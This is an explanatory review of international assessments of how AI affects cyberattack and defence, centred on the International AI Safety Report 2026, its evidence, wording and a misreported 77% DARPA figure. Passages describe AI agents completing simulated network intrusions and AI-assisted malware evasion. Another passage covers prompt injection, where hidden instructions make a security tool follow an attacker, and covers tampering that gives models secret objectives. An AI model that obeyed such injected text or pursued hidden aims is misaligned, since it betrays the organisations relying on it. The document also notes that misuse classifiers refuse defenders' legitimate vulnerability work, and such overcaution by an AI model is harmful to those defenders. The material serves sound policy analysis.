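# International assessments of AI's effect on cyberattack and cyberdefence

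## What these assessments try to measure, and what evidence they use

Since 2024 several international bodies have published assessments of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects cyberattack and cyberdefence: how far it helps people who break into computer systems, and how far it helps the people who protect them. Most of the concern is about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available or under development at a given time. The bodies differ in kind, and so does the material they work from:

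- The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert synthesis. An international group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reads the published studies and summarises them for governments.
- ENISA, the cybersecurity agency of the European Union (EU), and CERT-EU, the team that handles attacks on the EU's own institutions, are agencies with incident data. ENISA publishes a periodic threat landscape, a summary of recorded incidents and trends.
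- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. It tracks AI incidents and writes policy analysis for its members.
- The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies can draw on secret material.
- Financial supervisors, and bodies that coordinate them such as the G20's Financial Stability Board, look at whether an attack on one bank or supplier could spread through the financial system.
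- Forums bring companies, officials and researchers together around a joint paper, such as the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026).

National agencies supply much of the evidence. Two UK agencies appear often: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on attacks and helps victims respond to them, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models.

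### Four questions

People often confuse four questions that need different evidence: what AI can do in a test, whether attackers use it, how much it adds to what they could do without it, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

Capability is the easiest of these to establish, because a tester can give a model a task and watch what it does. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody had planted a way in.

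Use refers to what attackers do with AI, which may differ from what a model can do. Criminals may not yet have used a model against networks it could break into, and a criminal who uses AI every day may use it only to translate emails.

Uplift is how much more an attacker or defender can do with AI than without it. It comes in two forms. AI may let someone do something they couldn't do before, as when a beginner produces working attack code, or it may let a practised attacker do a familiar thing faster, more cheaply or to more victims. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported an NCSC warning of the second form. AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, but in the agency's view the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI-driven attacks can therefore rise markedly even when AI gives typical attackers no new capability.

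The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking easier relative to defending, or the reverse. The term comes from military studies, where, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), it refers to how much each side has to invest to win. AI can help attackers without shifting the balance. If it halves both the time attackers need to find a flaw and the time defenders need to repair it, the balance may stay the same. Even when the balance favours defenders, an attacker who spends a little will beat a company that spends nothing on defence.

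Results also depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers had AI agents attack their opponents' machines while defending identical machines of their own. Neither role did significantly better once a successful defence required repairing flaws while keeping the service online. This condition is reasonable, because secure systems are of little use to a hospital if they are offline.

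### An attack, stage by stage

An intrusion goes through several stages, from choosing a target to stealing data or doing damage. Specialists call these stages the attack chain. A criminal group might go through them, for example, to extort money from a freight company.

The group begins with reconnaissance, looking for firms that could afford a ransom and run a particular brand of remote-access software. An AI model can search company websites, job adverts and internet scans in minutes. The freight company could use the same model to list which of its own machines outsiders can reach, a list many companies don't have.

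Next the group needs a way in. The software's maker has just released an update that fixes a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break in. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update to find the flaw, then write an exploit, which is working code that uses it. AI makes this work faster. The time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack, and it is negative if the first attack comes before disclosure.

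On the defending side, AI could have helped the maker find the flaw before the software went on sale, and it can help the freight company decide which of forty waiting updates to install first. It helps less with the rest of the job, because somebody still has to take the system down at night, install the update and make sure the dispatch desk works in the morning.

Once inside, the group moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords until it reaches the file servers. An AI agent (a model that runs commands and acts on the results) can do some of this unattended. But each step leaves traces, and a defender's AI can read more login records than any human team could and flag unusual activity, such as one account logging in to thirty machines at three in the morning. The group then copies the files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. AI can help the group find the most embarrassing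 documents. The company's recovery depends mostly on whether it kept backups.

General arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders point both ways. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives both arguments. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee of security has to find and repair them all. Yet attackers commonly need several actions to finish an attack, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. AI can make it easier to break in by finding flaws, but it can also read logs, which makes the attacker's later actions riskier. Nobody can tell from these arguments alone which effect is larger.

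### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks are scored sets of tasks. AISI has tasks that each test one skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack over many steps. Its researchers also estimate time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI describes time horizons as inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

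A success on a cyber range is strong evidence that a model can carry out the attack under the test's conditions, but those conditions tend to favour the attacker. Usually nobody is defending the network, so a model can succeed even if its intrusion would be easy to detect. Testers also often disable the safeguards in the public version. Many tests measure only attack, but a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, also measured defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* records that one AI system in the contest found 77% of the artificial flaws and repaired 61%.

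To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, run at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers set 157 participants hacking challenges, including three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish, and gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half. Most of the differences in completion rates between the two groups were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technical participants by 5. Nearly all participants failed the harder attacks, whether or not they had AI.

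That result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain instructions that contained no expert knowledge. This tested the agent's capability, with almost no human involvement. Combined with the earlier trial, however, it points to large uplift, because a novice who got nowhere with a 2025 chatbot could now hand the entire job to an agent. This evidence applies only to undefended targets, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone leave out what defenders gain.

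Incident records are what victims, response teams and police write down after an attack. They are the best evidence of what attackers do to real organisations, though they cover only what someone notices and reports. They are weak evidence of AI's role, because a company in the middle of an intrusion can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, and has more urgent things to find out. The Paris Peace Forum says there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related, so two agencies that count "AI-enabled" attacks may be counting different things.

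Threat intelligence consists of reports on attackers and their methods, mostly from security companies, AI developers and government agencies. Each of these organisations sees only part of an attack. An AI developer can read what a malicious user asks its model to do, but seldom learns whether the break-in worked. Firms that monitor network traffic or run software on the victim's computer see the attack but not the conversation with the model. The developer of an open-weight model sees almost none of its use, because the parameters are published and anyone can run the model without oversight. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and many sell protection against the threat they describe.

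Academics can sometimes observe attackers more directly. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The posts are good evidence of what ordinary cybercriminals try and what they complain about, but poor evidence about state hackers and organised crime groups, which the study leaves aside.

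Surveys of security managers record what the managers believe they have seen and what they expect. They are useful for predicting budgets, but as evidence of AI use they have the same weakness as incident records, because a manager who reports an "AI-powered attack" has not seen the attacker use AI.

Assessors rely on expert judgement for everything else, including every statement about the future. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. With this approach, analysts can weigh evidence that no single dataset brings together, but outsiders cannot check the classified part.

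### Why a rise in attacks does not prove uplift

A country's cybersecurity agency might record 1,000 intrusions in one year and 1,300 in the next, while criminals are taking up AI. Even if 400 of the 1,300 cases showed signs of AI use, these figures alone would not be enough to show that AI caused the increase of 300.

Suppose 2,000 intrusions took place in each of two years. Victims noticed half of them in the first year and 65% in the second, after companies bought better monitoring. The number of intrusions noticed would rise from 1,000 to 1,300 even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

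The 400 cases with signs of AI do not prove uplift. The gangs behind them may have switched from buying ready-made scripts to asking a chatbot for similar ones, while breaking into the same kinds of company and succeeding as often as before. The count of AI-enabled attacks would then rise from zero to 400 without any uplift. Hughes and colleagues found something similar on real forums, where AI was replacing copied code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely among people who already had the skills. Beginners got more out of pre-made scripts than out of AI coding tools.

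Attack counts can also mislead, because the number of successful attacks may stay flat while attackers and defenders both become far more capable. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them, but it is equally plausible that attackers had not yet caught up or that their intrusions had not yet been discovered.

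None of the versions shows what the same attackers would have done over the same period without AI. A randomised trial provides this counterfactual by design, but only for volunteers in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be to compare attackers who lost access to AI because of some event with attackers who kept it. Incident records do not normally identify attackers well enough to make that comparison.

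### Words for probability

These assessments rely heavily on judgement, so their exact wording matters. Intelligence analysts use the term "estimative language" for words such as "likely" that express a probability and are sometimes defined by a published scale. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the scale that British analysts use, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

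| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because a figure like 55% would suggest a precision that their evidence rarely supports. The ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers an even chance, so an analyst who thinks the odds are even must choose a term for a higher or lower probability. Under the guidance, analysts should also avoid sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but give no idea of the odds. NCSC analysts apply the yardstick to every judgement, so when they wrote that AI would "almost certainly" go on making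 parts of intrusions more effective, they meant a probability of about 95% or more.

Confidence is a separate rating of high, moderate or low. It depends on how good the information is, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A judgement can therefore be "likely, with low confidence", which means that the analysts put the chance at 55% to 75% and that new information could easily change their estimate.

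Much writing about AI uses the same words without tying them to a scale. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a study that the CIA released in 1994, Wark measured how much readers' interpretations differ when there is no scale. Wark asked 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on common expressions, and treated a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most frequent one. "Likely" passed, with a meaning of 60% to 80%. "Might", "could" and "possibly" failed, and answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. "May" narrowly passed among the analysts with a meaning of roughly even odds, but many writers use it for anything that is not impossible.

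Readers who agree on what a phrase means may also differ from the writer. Wark's respondents took "almost certainly" to mean anything from 80% upwards, but on the British yardstick it starts at 95%. Some sentences don't imply any particular probability. The claim that AI "could" let a novice shut down a power grid is true whether the chance is 2% or 60%, and no later event would prove it wrong.

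## What the International AI Safety Report says about cyberattacks

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. The report judged that AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked groups were using them. It could not establish how much this had added to the harm from attacks, or whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Parts of this assessment were out of date within months, and the only cyber statistic in the executive summary, a success rate of 77%, is wrong as printed.

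### Who uses AI, and what difference it makes

The International AI Safety Report says there is "now strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies that observed such use on their own services. State-linked groups asked models to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities, find ways of evading detection and write code for hacking tools. Criminals can also buy packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, on underground marketplaces. Buyers need less skill than people who write these tools themselves.

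These records are good evidence of AI use but provide little information about its results. The International AI Safety Report therefore calls it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. It assesses AI's role in each main type of attack, but a recorded increase may come from AI, better detection or something else. In the cases it reviewed, AI had mostly made existing methods faster or increased their scale, and had not produced new kinds of attack.

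The International AI Safety Report is inconsistent about whether AI has increased the overall scale of cyberattacks. The key points at the start of its cyber section leave the question open, but the report later states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale". Both statements could be true if AI lets some groups attack more targets while the worldwide total rises for other reasons or hardly rises at all. The report doesn't draw that distinction, and the more cautious statement is safer to rely on.

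### What models did well in tests, and where they failed

Progress was uneven across the tasks that make up an attack. Models were strongest at finding flaws in publicly available code. The International AI Safety Report attributes this to the large amount of such code in training data. For instance, Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, of a kind that can let an attacker take control of a computer. However, models lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption.

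To show change over time, Bengio and colleagues chart the best AI scores on four benchmarks:

- CyberGym tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known vulnerability in real software.
- Cybench consists of professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the competitor has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.
- HonestCyberEval tests whether a model can exploit software automatically.
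- CyberSOCEval tests a defender's skill. The model reads logs from malware that somebody has run in an isolated environment, and has to work out what the malware does.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that AI's cyber skills improved in several areas, "at least in research settings". The qualification matters because the benchmarks don't test everything an attacker may need to do. CyberGym, for example, uses known flaws, so a high score shows that a model can reproduce them. This is useful to an attacker whose victims are slow to install updates, but it is a different skill from discovering new flaws. All four benchmarks set separate exercises rather than a whole attack. When a test gives the model a program's source code, the result doesn't reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

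The results of Anthropic's model Claude in two 2025 competitions varied greatly with the difficulty of the test. It finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, a contest at high-school level, but solved none of the challenges at PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals.

Two hacking competitions in March 2025 showed a milder version of the same contrast. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe how their organisation, Palisade Research, opened both to AI agents. In the smaller one, *AI vs. Humans*, 403 teams registered for 20 challenges. The best AI agent, CAI, solved 19 of them and came 20th, in the top 5%. A week later, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges in *Cyber Apocalypse*, which had more than 8,000 registered teams, and came 859th.

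The organisers made the smaller contest easy for AI to enter by choosing cryptography and reverse-engineering problems that an agent could solve on its own machine, and by setting the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. In *Cyber Apocalypse*, about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines. The rankings also make serious entrants look better than they are, because most people who enter an open contest never solve anything. Only 158 of the 403 teams solved even one challenge, and CAI was in the top 13% of those. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the harder contest that AI agents had about a 50% chance of solving challenges that took a median participant roughly an hour.

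Test scores can also be too low. A benchmark records a failure when a model gets stuck on something trivial, but a criminal using the model would fix the problem and carry on. Testers may also not have found the best way to use the model. Petrov and Volkov cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, on which models at first succeeded in 5% of the tasks involving one type of memory flaw and 24% of those involving a more advanced type. Another team changed the software around the model, without great difficulty, and raised these rates to 100% and 76%. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, five weeks of such work raised GPT-4o's success rate from 40% to 92%. Scores can also be too high if the questions were in the model's training data and it memorised the answers.

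### The 77% figure

The International AI Safety Report describes AI finding 77% of software vulnerabilities in three ways. In the executive summary, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". In the key points of the cyber section, the same result placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. In the main text, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had put in the software themselves.

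DARPA's contest doesn't fit the second version, because no human teams took part in the hunt and there was no field of 400 to rank a system against. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the contest using the organisers' database and the competitors' code. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the 2025 final, where each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help.

The organisers took real open-source programs written in C and Java and added flaws. Most of the flaws were handmade and modelled on past vulnerabilities, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce them from its training data. A system earned up to two points for discovering a flaw, provided it produced an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. It earned up to six points for a patch, a change to the code that removed the flaw and left the program working. It could also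 earn points for judging whether another tool's warning was correct, and for matching each patch to the right flaw.

DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the seven systems together found 54 different planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which meant the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The news site CyberScoop reported the 77% at the time as the combined result of the teams' models. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86% and the share patched to 68%.

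So the 77% was a joint score, and an outdated one. The results of the individual systems are in a paper by the winners, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, who still used the old total of 70:

| Team | Final place | Planted flaws found | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 43 (61%) | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 28 (40%) | $21,100 |
| Theori | 3 | 34 (49%) | $11,500 |
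| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 28 (40%) | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 5 | 28 (40%) | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 41 (59%) | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 1 (1%) | $700 |

The best single system found 61%, or 68% of the corrected total if its count of 43 stayed the same. No system reached 77% on either total. (By coincidence, 43 is both the number of flaws that Team Atlanta found and the number that all the teams together patched.)

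The "top 5% of over 400 teams" almost certainly comes from *AI vs. Humans*, the Palisade contest with 403 teams. The number of teams and the rank both match, and nearly all the teams that solved anything were human. Bengio and colleagues name no source for the ranking, but they cite the study of that contest elsewhere in the same section. The contest was certainly separate from DARPA's challenge, which Petrov and Volkov mention as the only similar competition they know of and say focused on defence. Somebody condensing the section appears to have joined a sentence about one contest to a sentence about the other.

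A correct summary would say that seven autonomous systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, that the best of them found 43, and that an AI agent in a different contest finished in the top 5% of 403 teams. The broader finding that AI systems are good at discovering vulnerabilities still holds. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence for that finding, but the executive summary leaves this out.

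Leaving out the patches misleads readers more than the arithmetic does. DARPA ran the contest to improve defence, and the scoring rewarded repair more than discovery. The teams' systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. The executive summary puts the result under malicious use, beside the statement that AI can write malicious code, and doesn't mention that the same systems repaired most of the vulnerabilities they found.

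It is also unclear how much of the result was due to what most readers would call AI. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, and spent $1,100 on language models, compared with the winner's $29,400. According to Zhang and colleagues, its system looked for bugs mainly with conventional program analysis and fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. The system used language models for supporting tasks, such as suggesting initial inputs. Fuzzing was already powerful without them. Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, from which the organisers drew the contest's programs, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. The team came sixth because its system produced few good patches, and its repair score was less than a tenth of Team Atlanta's. The contest is therefore stronger evidence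 that language models help with repair than that they help with discovery, though the seven systems differed in many ways and were not a controlled comparison.

The conditions were favourable for an attacker, because the systems had the full source code and ready-made harnesses, which are small programs that feed inputs to the right part of the software. The organisers did not score five projects that lacked harnesses. The contest also did not require the further work needed to turn a crash into control of someone else's computer.

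### Malware, and why long attacks failed

AI can write malicious code, disguise it from antivirus software and adapt hacking tools to a particular target. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that, while running on a victim's machine, contacts an AI service to get new code that antivirus software won't recognise.

Bengio and colleagues think this approach has a serious practical weakness, because the malware depends on somebody else's service and stops working when the provider suspends the attacker's account. The attacker could avoid that by putting a model inside the malware, but capable models were too large and needed too much computing power to run unnoticed on an ordinary victim's computer.

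An attacker could get round this obstacle by running an open-weight model privately and having the malware call a server that the attacker controls. The International AI Safety Report doesn't consider this option here, although its later discussion of safeguards supplies the relevant facts. Defenders could still look for that server and block it, as they do with the servers that ordinary malware reports to, but they would lose the quick remedy of closing an account.

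Researchers had shown that AI systems could probe laboratory networks for weaknesses by themselves, but the systems could not reliably complete a long, multi-stage attack. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

These failures add up quickly. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, and a model that makes a mistake cannot recover. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes about 36% of intrusions. At 99%, it completes about 82%. A modest gain in reliability, or some ability to notice and undo mistakes, can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Such a finding can go out of date very fast, and some of the evidence was already old. One of the four studies that the International AI Safety Report cites for these failures dates from 2023.

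The International AI Safety Report concluded that cyberattacks involving AI still usually combined human and AI work. A person chose the strategy, split the operation into steps and stepped in when something went wrong, while the model wrote code or identified targets. The closest case to an exception was an intrusion that one AI developer reported in November 2025, in which its model carried out most of the operation and people intervened only at a few decisions.

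The International AI Safety Report states in its key points that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks "autonomously". It then says that nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. The second statement is much weaker, because incident records contain little information about AI's role.

### Attackers, defenders and the obstacles to adoption

Bengio and colleagues take no side on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. They note that many of the same skills are useful for both attack and defence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced agents that look for vulnerabilities and repair them. Researchers had also suggested that AI could rewrite large, old programs to be more secure, which would remove whole groups of flaws at once. Better tests of new models before release also give some early warning.

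The International AI Safety Report says that the balance between attack and defence will depend partly on decisions about who gets access to models, what research is funded and what standards AI tools have to meet. Standards are a particular problem for defenders, because reliability is essential in critical sectors and there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools. A power company that lets an AI agent change the settings on its control systems needs good reason to believe that the agent won't cause a blackout. Criminals can use less reliable tools, because if a tool crashes many of the machines they attack, they can move on to others.

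This argument seems stronger than the familiar one that an attacker needs only one flaw, because it concerns delay, which people can measure and shorten. It also applies to some organisations more than others. A software company can immediately try an AI tool on a copy of its code and discard the bad suggestions, while a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may wait years for a product that its suppliers and insurers accept.

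Adopting AI also gives attackers something new to attack. In a technique known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in emails or web pages, and a security tool that reads them may follow those instructions instead of its owner's. An attacker can also corrupt the data that an AI system relies on, or interfere with the system before the customer receives it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an organisation whose defences depend on a compromised AI system could be open to other threats too. They also discuss the possibility that someone could tamper with a model during development so that it secretly pursues another aim. Researchers have trained models to have simple hidden objectives, but it was unknown whether an outsider could do this in practice, and experts disagreed about whether ordinary security measures would prevent it.

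Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. AI companies block accounts that they link to known attackers, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse, such as a request to write malware. But a request for code that triggers a known flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from an engineer checking whether their company's own server is at risk. Andrew Carney, the programme manager of DARPA's contest, reported signs that finding a flaw may help a system write the patch, so a model that refuses to find flaws may be worse at fixing them.

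The International AI Safety Report describes this as a dilemma for governments but, in keeping with its policy, makes no recommendations. Some developers had begun to offer certain products only to vetted organisations. Vetting spares developers from having to guess a user's intentions from a single request, but it does not limit access to open-weight models, and small organisations may be the last to be approved.

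### How the judgement changed between editions

The International AI Safety Report began with an interim report in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025. On cyberattacks, the next edition reports that results from tests and competitions since then suggest AI systems have become more capable, and that evidence has emerged of attackers using AI in real operations.

The change came in stages, because the writers had begun to publish shorter updates between editions. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *First Key Update*, revised several of their judgements on cyberattacks, and four months later they worded most of them differently again:

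| Subject | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use by attackers | AI companies report that groups "are actively using AI models" | "now strong evidence" |
| Effect on attacks | AI "could make it cheaper and faster" to attack on a large scale | AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" |
| Complete attacks without human help | "significant weaknesses" | "cannot yet execute them autonomously" |
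| Offence–defence balance | "currently unclear" how it will evolve | "remains uncertain" who will benefit more |
| DARPA's contest | 77% of "synthetic software vulnerabilities" | 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software" |

The International AI Safety Report first relayed companies' accounts of attackers using AI and later endorsed them. It also went from describing AI's effect on attacks as possible to stating it as fact, although its own key points retract that statement. Its judgement on whether AI can carry out complete attacks became firmer at an odd time. The one new case it added, an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, pointed the other way, so "significant weaknesses" would have held up better than "cannot".

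The International AI Safety Report's assessment of the offence–defence balance hardly changed between October and February, but the reasoning behind it did. In October, the report weighed the attacker's advantage of needing only one flaw against the defender's many chances to notice an intrusion. By February, it mainly discussed access, funding and standards, which governments and companies can influence.

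A few points in the October text have no real counterpart in the February 2026 text. The October text warned that the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. It also noted that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used software, so AI adds to the number of flaws as well as to the number of people and machines looking for them. It opened with an NCSC forecast for the years to 2027, whereas the February cyber section contains no dated forecast.

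The wording also shows when the errors about the 77% figure appeared. The October text already credited the joint result to "one AI system", but it correctly described the flaws as synthetic and gave the share that the systems had patched. The February text left out the patched share, and its summaries described the planted flaws simply as vulnerabilities in real software, in one place adding a ranking from another contest.

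Bengio's *Second Key Update*, published in November 2025, was about technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page on the series in June 2026. The page lists these two updates, both older than the February edition.

### Which findings have gone out of date

The report's finding that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks no longer holds. Sperisen and colleagues tested an agent with models available two months after the report's publication, and it completed three simulated attacks almost unaided. Later in the year, two OpenAI models got through AISI's simulated company network. Nobody was defending these test networks, but the laboratory settings in which earlier models lost track of the task were also undefended.

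The report's conclusion that a person has to plan the operation and correct the model's errors is out of date along with that finding. Its statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world was accurate for the period it covered, which ended in November 2025, but it also became outdated during 2026.

The contest results need a date whenever they are quoted. Claude's failure to solve anything at PlaidCTF and the estimate that AI agents could do about an hour's worth of human work both apply to models from 2025. DARPA's finalists used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so even the corrected 86% is a poor guide to what the same kind of system could find now.

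The report's uncertainty about cause and effect has held up better. Even the NCSC's warning of a marked rise in AI-driven attacks doesn't show how much AI has added to the total number of attacks.

The International AI Safety Report's point about adoption has probably become more important. Attackers can use a more capable model on the day it comes out. A hospital or a power company first has to find out whether it can trust the model with its systems, and it can't learn that from a higher score on a cyber range.

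## How the International AI Safety Report weighs evidence and words its findings

A team of just over 30 people, chaired by Bengio, wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. They had full discretion over its content, and no government could change it. Bengio has final responsibility for the report as chair. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an international advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers used the comments they found appropriate.

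Publicity for the report often gives a larger number. A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP credits over 100 independent experts as authors, and the report's introduction also puts more than 100 people in the "writing team". That figure includes the advisory panel, whose members gave only technical feedback. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one panel member.

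The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text relies on these four companies' own accounts of how attackers use AI. They can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice, but they also have an interest in how the text describes them. The cyber section also quotes security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which are not on the list of reviewers.

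The UK government commissioned the series and owns the copyright. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The writers are independent in that they decide on the wording, but the UK government helps to organise the work. The writers make no policy recommendations.

### What kind of consensus this is

The UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), calls for collaboration to reach a consensus, and allows the writers to record dissenting views where differences remain. The first edition's contributors said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Knott's seminar slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*. According to the second edition's disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that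 supported the work.

So nobody has personally endorsed any particular finding about cyberattacks. "Consensus" can only mean that specialists nominated by 29 countries, including China, India and the UK, could object to the draft, and that the writers decided how to handle the objections. This review makes it unlikely that a finding is just one country's talking point, but it is weaker evidence that the finding is correct, because the mistaken 77% figure went through the same process. The United States is not among the 29 countries. Bengio has said that US officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

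Government delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for governments to disown the wording later. The International AI Safety Report has no such step, so governments cannot weaken its wording but are not committed to it either.

The cyber section describes an open disagreement between experts on only one subject, tampering with a model during its development. It states that "some researchers" worry that tampering could give a small group covert influence over powerful models, and cites an article by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Davidson and Hadshar belong to the report's own writing group. Specialists often cite their own work, and this is not improper, but most readers would take "some researchers" to mean other people.

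Bengio and colleagues say only that the outcome for the offence–defence balance is uncertain. A reader can't tell whether all the experts are unsure, or whether some are confident that attackers will gain and others are just as confident that defenders will. A government would want to know which, because more data may help if everyone is unsure, but if there are two confident camps, it would be better to find out what they disagree about.

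### Four graded judgements

The cyber section weighs evidence most explicitly in a table of four kinds of threat. For each one, Bengio and colleagues give the trend between 2024 and 2025, the evidence that attackers use AI, and a judgement of how far AI contributed to the trend:

| Threat | Trend | Evidence of AI use | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Confirmed in real operations | "Very likely" contributed |
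| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Confirmed in real operations | "Likely" contributed |
| Stealing data and passwords | Increase | "Indications" that AI can meaningfully assist | Appears limited, "likely secondary to other factors" |
| Developing attacks and exploits | Increase | "Indications" that AI can meaningfully assist | Appears to have contributed, but "likely secondary" |

The report's firmest judgement is about phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and deepfakes. Microsoft reported that identity-based attacks, which target people's accounts, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and the World Economic Forum reported a sharp increase in phishing and similar deception in 2024. CrowdStrike and Fortinet supply evidence of AI use, such as realistic fake videos that get fraudsters past identity checks. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons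 for "very likely": AI is clearly capable of this kind of deception, and several sources report that multiple attackers use it. These reasons make it hard to believe that AI had no effect, but they don't show how large the effect was. The 32% figure is also an imprecise measure of phishing and deepfakes, because identity-based attacks include plain password guessing. And one of the quotations under "confirmed" use is Microsoft's remark that the escalation "may reflect" growing use of AI, which suggests a possible cause without confirming it.

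Influence operations are covert campaigns to sway opinion in another country. As evidence of the trend, the table quotes US intelligence agencies' prediction that such campaigns "will almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume", but a forecast can't show what happened in 2024 and 2025. The evidence of AI use is better because Microsoft, OpenAI and the EU's diplomatic service all describe it. The diplomatic service is the only source outside industry that the table quotes on AI use for any of the four threats. Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they chose "likely" for influence operations and "very likely" for phishing. The only visible difference is that the phishing entry also mentions AI's clear ability to do the task.

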